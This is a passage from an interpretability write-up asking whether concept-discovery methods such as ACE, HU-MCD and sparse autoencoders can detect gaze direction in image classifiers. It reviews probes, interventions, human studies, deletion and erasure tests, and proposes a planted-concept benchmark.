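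Photographs of ordinary animals would be a better start than Ambivision's ambiguous pictures, which the classifier may mislabel. Each photograph should appear with its mirror image, so that the probe cannot use the species to predict gaze direction. Mirroring also reverses the animal's position, so the experimenter would have to vary where the animals appear in the frame. She should hold out some species for testing and try several layers, in case the network stops distinguishing left from right before the layer that ACE uses. The probe should predict $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and she should train it separately on each kind of input. Otherwise it might fail on eye segments only because its training data contained none.

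| Result | Where the direction is probably lost |
|---|---|
| Low accuracy on whole photographs and head crops | In the model, unless it encodes gaze in a non-linear form |
| Low on whole photographs, high on head crops | In averaging over the picture, or because the head is too small |
| High on head crops, low on eye segments | In the segments |
| High on the segments, but each cluster mixes left and right | In the clustering |
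| High on the segments, and the clusters separate left from right | In pruning, scoring or naming the clusters |

Testing the probe on two more inputs would make the result for segments easier to interpret. One is a whole head on a grey background, which has the same artificial surroundings as an isolated eye but keeps the parts of the head together. The other is the activation at the eye's location in the intact photograph. If the probe succeeds on that activation but fails on the isolated eye, it probably fails because the surroundings are missing.

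This establishes what the network encodes, and an intervention is needed to find out whether it uses it. Let $v$ be the unit vector along which the probe finds the horizontal part of gaze, and let $a$ be the activation after subtracting the average. The experimenter can reverse left and right by computing

$$a' = a - 2(a \cdot v)\,v ,$$

which changes the sign of the horizontal part and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ as it was. She then adds the average back and passes the result through the rest of the network. For the duck-rabbit, she would measure how much the lead of "duck" over "rabbit" changes, and compare this with changes of the same size in random directions.

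Ding's interventions on PixArt-α show why she would have to measure the class scores themselves. Removing the plane for viewing direction at one layer raised the error of a probe at the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing six other dimensions with at least as much variance raised it only to 9, so later layers evidently depended on the plane for this information. Yet when Ding held the plane at a new direction, 90 or 180 degrees away, while the model generated a picture, the view turned by at most 7 degrees. The spheres' material and shadows changed instead.

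A single intervention that has no effect would not settle whether the classifier uses gaze either. When Ding rotated the plane by 180 degrees, a probe at the next layer was off by 95 degrees, but one at the last layer was off by only 29, so the model had largely recovered the original direction from information elsewhere in its activations. A classifier might do the same with gaze, so the experimenter would have to reverse the gaze direction at several layers and at every location that encodes it. If "duck" kept the same lead even then, gaze probably did not affect the decision, and an explanation that left it out would be accurate.

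## What the evaluation methods can and cannot show

Reversing the gaze direction inside a classifier tests a concept that the experimenter has already named. Most published evaluations of discovery methods start from the concepts a method returns, and check whether people understand them and whether the classifier depends on them. If ACE returns no concept for gaze direction, these evaluations cannot score it, and ACE's scores for wheels and jerseys stay the same.

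### Asking people about the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts on 30 people using a task called intruder detection, in which participants saw six pictures at a time and picked the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and fifteen used concepts labelled by hand. Participants found the intruder 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for the hand-labelled ones, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The difference was about a third of a question per person, and both scores were so near the maximum that the test could hardly have shown a larger one.

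In a second questionnaire, participants chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56 per cent used the most frequent word or a synonym. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

Both tests could misjudge a gaze concept. Suppose a method returned "looking left" and illustrated it with a fox, a duck, a horse, a cat and an owl, all looking left. If the intruder was a fox looking right, many people would probably pick one of the birds instead, and a correct concept would fail. If all five examples were foxes looking left and the intruder was a wheel, people would easily find the wheel and most would write "fox". The concept would pass both tests without anyone noticing the direction.

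Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task. Their 41 participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and had to choose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Participants also marked the concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words. The similarity scores in the table measure how close these descriptions are in meaning, and a score of 1 would mean that their meanings were identical.

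| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched to the right concept | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description no other concept in the question received | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of one concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

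HU-MCD's lead is large and statistically significant on every measure in the table that Grobrügge and colleagues tested. ACE scored 99 per cent for intruder detection because people can easily tell its concepts from an outsider, but its 43 per cent reflects how often they confuse those concepts with others of the same class.

MCD is the only one of the three methods that does not use segments, and it did worst at matching. This does not necessarily mean that its concepts are worse. Participants saw them as blocky heatmaps, which Grobrügge and colleagues consider ambiguous because the blocks need not follow object outlines. The matching score therefore reflects both how well a method discovers concepts and how well it displays them. Showing MCD's concepts with the clean outlines that HU-MCD gets from SAM would help to separate the two. The current test favours methods whose concepts fill a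 neatly outlined region, which a concept like gaze direction does not.

People also seem to dislike variety among a concept's examples. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. It explained each of its 60 decisions with five picture snippets, which Müller had chosen by hand. The average ratings, from 0 to 100, were:

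- 62.8 when the snippets matched the photograph in both the person's action and their relation to the tracks,
- 54.8 when the relation matched but the actions varied,
- 56.6 when the relation matched but all five snippets showed the same wrong action,
- 39.9 when the action matched but the relation varied,
- 31.9 when only something superficial matched, such as red clothing.

Participants rated varied actions no higher than a consistent mistake, although Müller had expected them to appreciate the variety because it suggests that the AI has grasped what makes a situation dangerous. People might similarly mark down a "looking left" concept that covers foxes, ducks and owls because of the variety that makes it general.

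The study also gives some reason for optimism, because people can recognise a property that is not a region. Even when the actions varied, 94 per cent of the labels participants wrote mentioned the relation to the tracks. However, participants rarely mentioned gaze. In one of the six scenarios, a person close to the tracks was looking away, but only 1.0 per cent of all explanations referred to gaze or to what the person could see. Even if all of these came from the ten trials with that scenario, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the explanations there. Participants may well have seen where people were looking and thought the tracks more important. Someone naming a concept from its examples could overlook gaze for the same reason.

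### Removing concepts from pictures

A concept that people understand may have no influence on the classifier. To test whether the concepts they found had any, Ghorbani and colleagues cut up 1,000 new images from the 100 classes and assigned each segment to the concept it most resembled. They looked for the *smallest sufficient concepts*, the fewest needed for a correct prediction, by adding concepts in order of importance. The top five brought accuracy to about 80 per cent of its original level. They also looked for the *smallest destroying concepts*, the fewest whose removal makes the prediction wrong, by removing concepts from complete images. Without the top five, the classifier got more than 80 per cent of its previously correct predictions wrong.

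Grobrügge and colleagues used the same two tests but called them concept insertion and concept deletion. They ranked the concepts separately for each picture and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels they had covered, so that a concept would not look important merely because it was large. On 500 images, deleting HU-MCD's concepts lowered accuracy faster than deleting those of ACE or MCD. In the insertion test, HU-MCD did about as well as MCD or better, while ACE did little better than a random order.

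These results are good evidence that the regions matter to the classifier. They are much weaker evidence about gaze, because deletion removes pixels, and no set of pixels contains only the direction. Covering a fox's head removes the eyes, ears and muzzle along with the direction, and the whole loss of accuracy would count towards "head". Covering only the eyes leaves the muzzle, from which a network could still detect which way the head is pointing. A concept can therefore remain in the activations after its most obvious pixels are gone. Insertion has a similar problem, because adding a direction to an empty picture requires adding an object that points that way.

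The procedure also leaves out some segments and concepts that might capture gaze. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded segments whose activations fitted none of the concepts well, and they deleted or inserted only concepts present in at least 75 per cent of the images. If half of the foxes look left, "looking left" would not reach that threshold even if HU-MCD had found it.

### Completeness and erasure inside the network

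Completeness can register that a concept is missing. Yeh and colleagues introduced it as the extent to which the concepts are enough to recover the model's prediction. HU-MCD calculates it from its decomposition of the class score into the concepts' contributions and a remainder. Let $\phi$ be the activation at the network's last layer and $w$ the weights for one class. If $P\phi$ is the part of the activation that lies in the space covered by all the concepts together, the class score, apart from a constant, is

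$$w \cdot \phi = w \cdot P\phi + w \cdot (\phi - P\phi).$$

The second term is the remainder. HU-MCD also splits the weights in this way to get one completeness value for the whole class. In Grobrügge and colleagues' introductory example, this value is 0.66, so the concepts leave about a third unexplained. But this value doesn't show whether the missing third concerns gaze, fur or something without a name.

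A high value can also be misleading. Suppose a classifier gives the duck-rabbit a score of 10.0 for "duck" and 9.7 for "rabbit", and the discovered concepts contribute 9.5 to each. The concepts then account for 95 per cent of the "duck" score and 98 per cent of the "rabbit" score, but for none of the 0.3 difference between them. If the classifier used gaze direction to distinguish the two animals, the discovered concepts could miss it entirely. For ambiguous pictures, it would be better to measure how much of the *difference* between two class scores the concepts explain.

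Gaze would also count as explained under the completeness measure if it were one of the dimensions of HU-MCD's "head" subspace, even though HU-MCD does not report positions within a subspace.

Researchers can avoid the problem of choosing pixels by removing a concept from the activations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, did this with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. They obtained a vector for each concept by running captions about it through CLIP's text encoder, and linear maps translated between CLIP's activations and those of the classifier. To erase a single concept with unit vector $c$ from an activation $z$, one can subtract its component:

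$$z' = z - (c \cdot z)\,c .$$

When there are several concepts, one of their procedures sets the erased ones to zero and keeps the strengths of the others unchanged.

Canizales and colleagues then searched for two types of minimal concept set. A set is sufficient if erasing every other concept in the vocabulary preserves the prediction, and contrastive if erasing only that set changes the prediction. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" alone for some pictures of deer. Thousands of sets were possible, but ten or fewer usually covered every picture of a given kind.

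This method could test gaze direction without deleting a head, but someone would first have to add gaze to the vocabulary. Omitting gaze can also distort the results for other concepts. The procedure with preserved strengths changes an activation only within the space that the listed vectors span, so information about gaze outside that space remains. A set of concepts could therefore appear sufficient while the network was also relying on gaze.

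The results also depend on the erasure method. For pictures that one network correctly classified as cars, the same search found an average of 8.0 contrastive sets per picture with the procedure described above, and 16.4 and 3.0 with two older ones. Some of the most common sufficient or contrastive sets made little sense, including "fairy" and "coal" for satellite pictures of annual crops that CLIP classified correctly. A vector that CLIP's text encoder produces for "looking left" might likewise represent something else, so an experimenter would have to check it against pictures with known gaze directions before erasing it.

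### Comparing the concepts with labels

Evaluators can count what a method has missed if they know beforehand what it should find. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues call this rediscovery in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They learned concepts without labels from DINOv3's activations for ImageNet pictures. They then compared these concepts with the labels in ADE20K, a collection of photographs whose contents people have outlined and named. For each class, such as "person" or "toilet", they looked for the single concept whose activity best predicted which image patches belonged to that class.

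Average precision, one of their measures, is 1 if a concept is more active on every patch of the class than on any patch outside it. They counted a class as found if at least one concept had an average precision of 0.3 or higher. Purity is the share of correct patches among the 16 on which a concept is most active.

| Method | Active concepts per patch | Mean average precision | Classes found | Purity |
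|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Semi-NMF, a relative of NMF | 256 | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 379 | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 64 | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

K-means has the highest purity and finds the fewest classes. Its strongest examples alone would suggest that it worked very well, and only a comparison with a list of expected concepts reveals how much it missed. The results support using sparse autoencoders, though even the best one missed over 40 per cent of the classes. They don't measure ACE's performance, because Beattie and colleagues clustered patches from intact photographs instead of isolated segments.

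ADE20K's labels all refer to regions, so the study can't show whether any of these methods would find gaze. Its scoring would also penalize a gaze concept that is active in an unexpected place. For example, the "Elsewhere" atom for foxes would score badly because it is active on patches outside the fox.

In another experiment, Beattie and colleagues looked for ten labelled body parts of fish and found seven by the same criterion. Parts that covered more patches were easier to find, so the eye, which is usually small, may be harder.

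Their experiment with butterflies came closer to an abstract concept. It concerned two species of *Heliconius* whose subspecies imitate each other's wing patterns. For each image, Beattie and colleagues took a feature's highest activity anywhere in the picture, and then ranked the features by

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right| .$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pictures of the two butterflies, and $U$ is the number of pairs, with one picture of each butterfly, in which the feature is more active for the first. The result is 1 if the feature separates them perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. An expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked features for each of three pairs of mimics, and 60 to 100 per cent of these features matched traits that biologists already used. The top features included the shape of the rays on the hindwing and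 the position of a red patch on the forewing.

Placement is a relation between the patch and the wing, so this is some evidence that a dictionary can capture more than the presence of a part. However, the feature might only respond to red scales next to a particular vein. The ranking would suit gaze well, because the feature need not be active on any particular part of the animal. An analyst could rank the atoms of an existing dictionary by how well they separate pictures of left-looking and right-looking animals. She would need labels for the ranking, but not for learning the dictionary.

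Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, added a test of whether a matched atom responds to the right property. They trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 atoms on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. For the labels, they used 312 attributes of birds, which describe the colours, shapes and patterns of body parts, and the object names in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They matched each label to a group of up to three atoms and counted the group as active if any of its members was. The agreement is

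$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of pictures that have the attribute and activate the group, $FP$ the number that only activate it, and $FN$ the number that only have the attribute.

They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird's breast changing from plain to spotted. The atoms for "spotted" should become active and those for "plain" inactive. The score adds the two changes, so it is 2 if both always happen and about 0 if the atoms do not react to the edit.

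All the autoencoders matched the labels much less well than linear probes trained on the same activations, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the dictionaries had not isolated. In one common design, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 atoms, but responded much worse to the edited pictures. Klotz and colleagues also checked whether popular measures could distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one. A score for whether each atom responds to similar images hardly changed, even when they replaced the activations with random numbers, so a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary contains meaningful concepts.

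Neither set of labels in this study covers which way an animal is facing, and the edited bird pictures were supposed to keep the pose the same. The editing approach would still work for gaze if the generator turned the head and changed nothing else.

The edited pairs would be essential, because the matching score alone can be badly wrong for gaze. If ten species are equally common, half of the animals look left, and the dictionary has a separate atom for each species looking left, the best single atom gets an $F_1$ of only 0.18 and the best group of three gets 0.46. An atom that is active on every animal gets 0.67, although it does not distinguish left from right. That atom would score zero on pairs in which the animal turns its head. The method also treats atoms as either on or off, so it would miss one that was weakly active for animals looking right and strongly active for those looking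 left.

### A test with planted gaze

To test fairly whether these methods can find gaze, experimenters need a classifier that certainly uses it. They can plant the concept by training a network on pictures in which only that concept predicts the label. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they wrote captions into their training pictures. Klotz and colleagues describe an existing benchmark that pastes several objects into one image and tests whether each object has its own atom. In both cases the planted concept is something visible.

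For gaze, the experimenter could render three-dimensional models of animals and label each picture "left" or "right" according to where the animal is looking. She would vary the species, position in the frame, drawing style, lighting and body direction independently of the label. In a first version, the eyes could point straight ahead in the head. In a second, they would turn separately, so an animal with its head turned 30 degrees to the left and its eyes turned 40 degrees to the right relative to the head would be labeled "right".

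Before running any discovery method, she should test the classifier on species that were not in its training data. If it fails, it may have learned a separate rule for each species. If it classifies new species correctly but follows the head when the head and eyes point in different directions, it has learned head direction, and she should expect a discovery method to find that concept.

A second classifier would provide both controls. It would learn from the same pictures, but its label would depend only on whether the animal wears a red collar. Half of the animals wear one, regardless of gaze direction. The collar is a visible part, so it serves as a positive control. If a method cannot find the collar in the second classifier, its failure to find gaze in the first is not evidence of a special difficulty with abstract concepts. The second classifier is also a negative control for gaze,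 because gaze is irrelevant to its label.

| | Classifier trained on gaze | Classifier trained on the collar |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | The method should find it and give it a large effect | Any effect should be close to zero |
| Collar | Any effect should be close to zero | The method should find it and give it a large effect |

If a method reports the same important concepts for both classifiers, its results reflect the pictures rather than the networks, because both classifiers see identical pictures. The second classifier could encode gaze without using it, so a method may legitimately find gaze there but should not report it as important.

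ACE analyses one class at a time. Every animal in the class "left" looks left, so the pictures ACE clusters do not differ in gaze direction. The experimenter should therefore run every method on the two classes separately and then on all the pictures together. Giving ACE ready-made outlines of whole heads in one condition would also show whether its usual segments prevent it from finding gaze direction.

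Three measures would cover the different ways to succeed. The first is *recovery*, or how well the discovered concepts predict gaze direction. The experimenter would record how active each concept is in every picture, then find the single concept that best separates left from right, the best pair, and the best combination of all the concepts. If only the combination works, the information is present but no single concept represents it. The experimenter would have to choose the concepts on one set of pictures and score them on another set showing different species. With 200 pictures and 16,384 concepts that are on or off at random, the best concept would match the labels about 64 per cent of the time by chance.

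The second measure is the *causal effect*. Let $m$ be the lead of "left" over "right" in the classifier's scores. For a picture $x$, the experimenter can render $x^*$, the same scene with the gaze reversed. She can also leave the picture alone and reverse the discovered concept in its activation, which gives a lead of $m'$. The ratio

$$E = \frac{m' - m(x)}{m(x^*) - m(x)}$$

compares the two changes. It is close to 1 if changing the concept has the same effect as turning the animal's gaze, and close to 0 if the concept does nothing. Random directions of the same size provide a baseline. For the collar classifier, turning the gaze should barely change the scores, which makes the ratio unstable, so she would report the change $m' - m(x)$ by itself.

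The last measure is *naming*. People who do not know the study's purpose would describe a concept in their own words. Some would see the method's normal display, and others would see matched pairs, in which the same animal appears once with the concept strongly active and once with it weakly active. Judges who do not know which display each person saw would count the descriptions that mention direction. If people write "head" for the normal display and "looking left" for the pairs, the method has found gaze direction and only its display needs to change.
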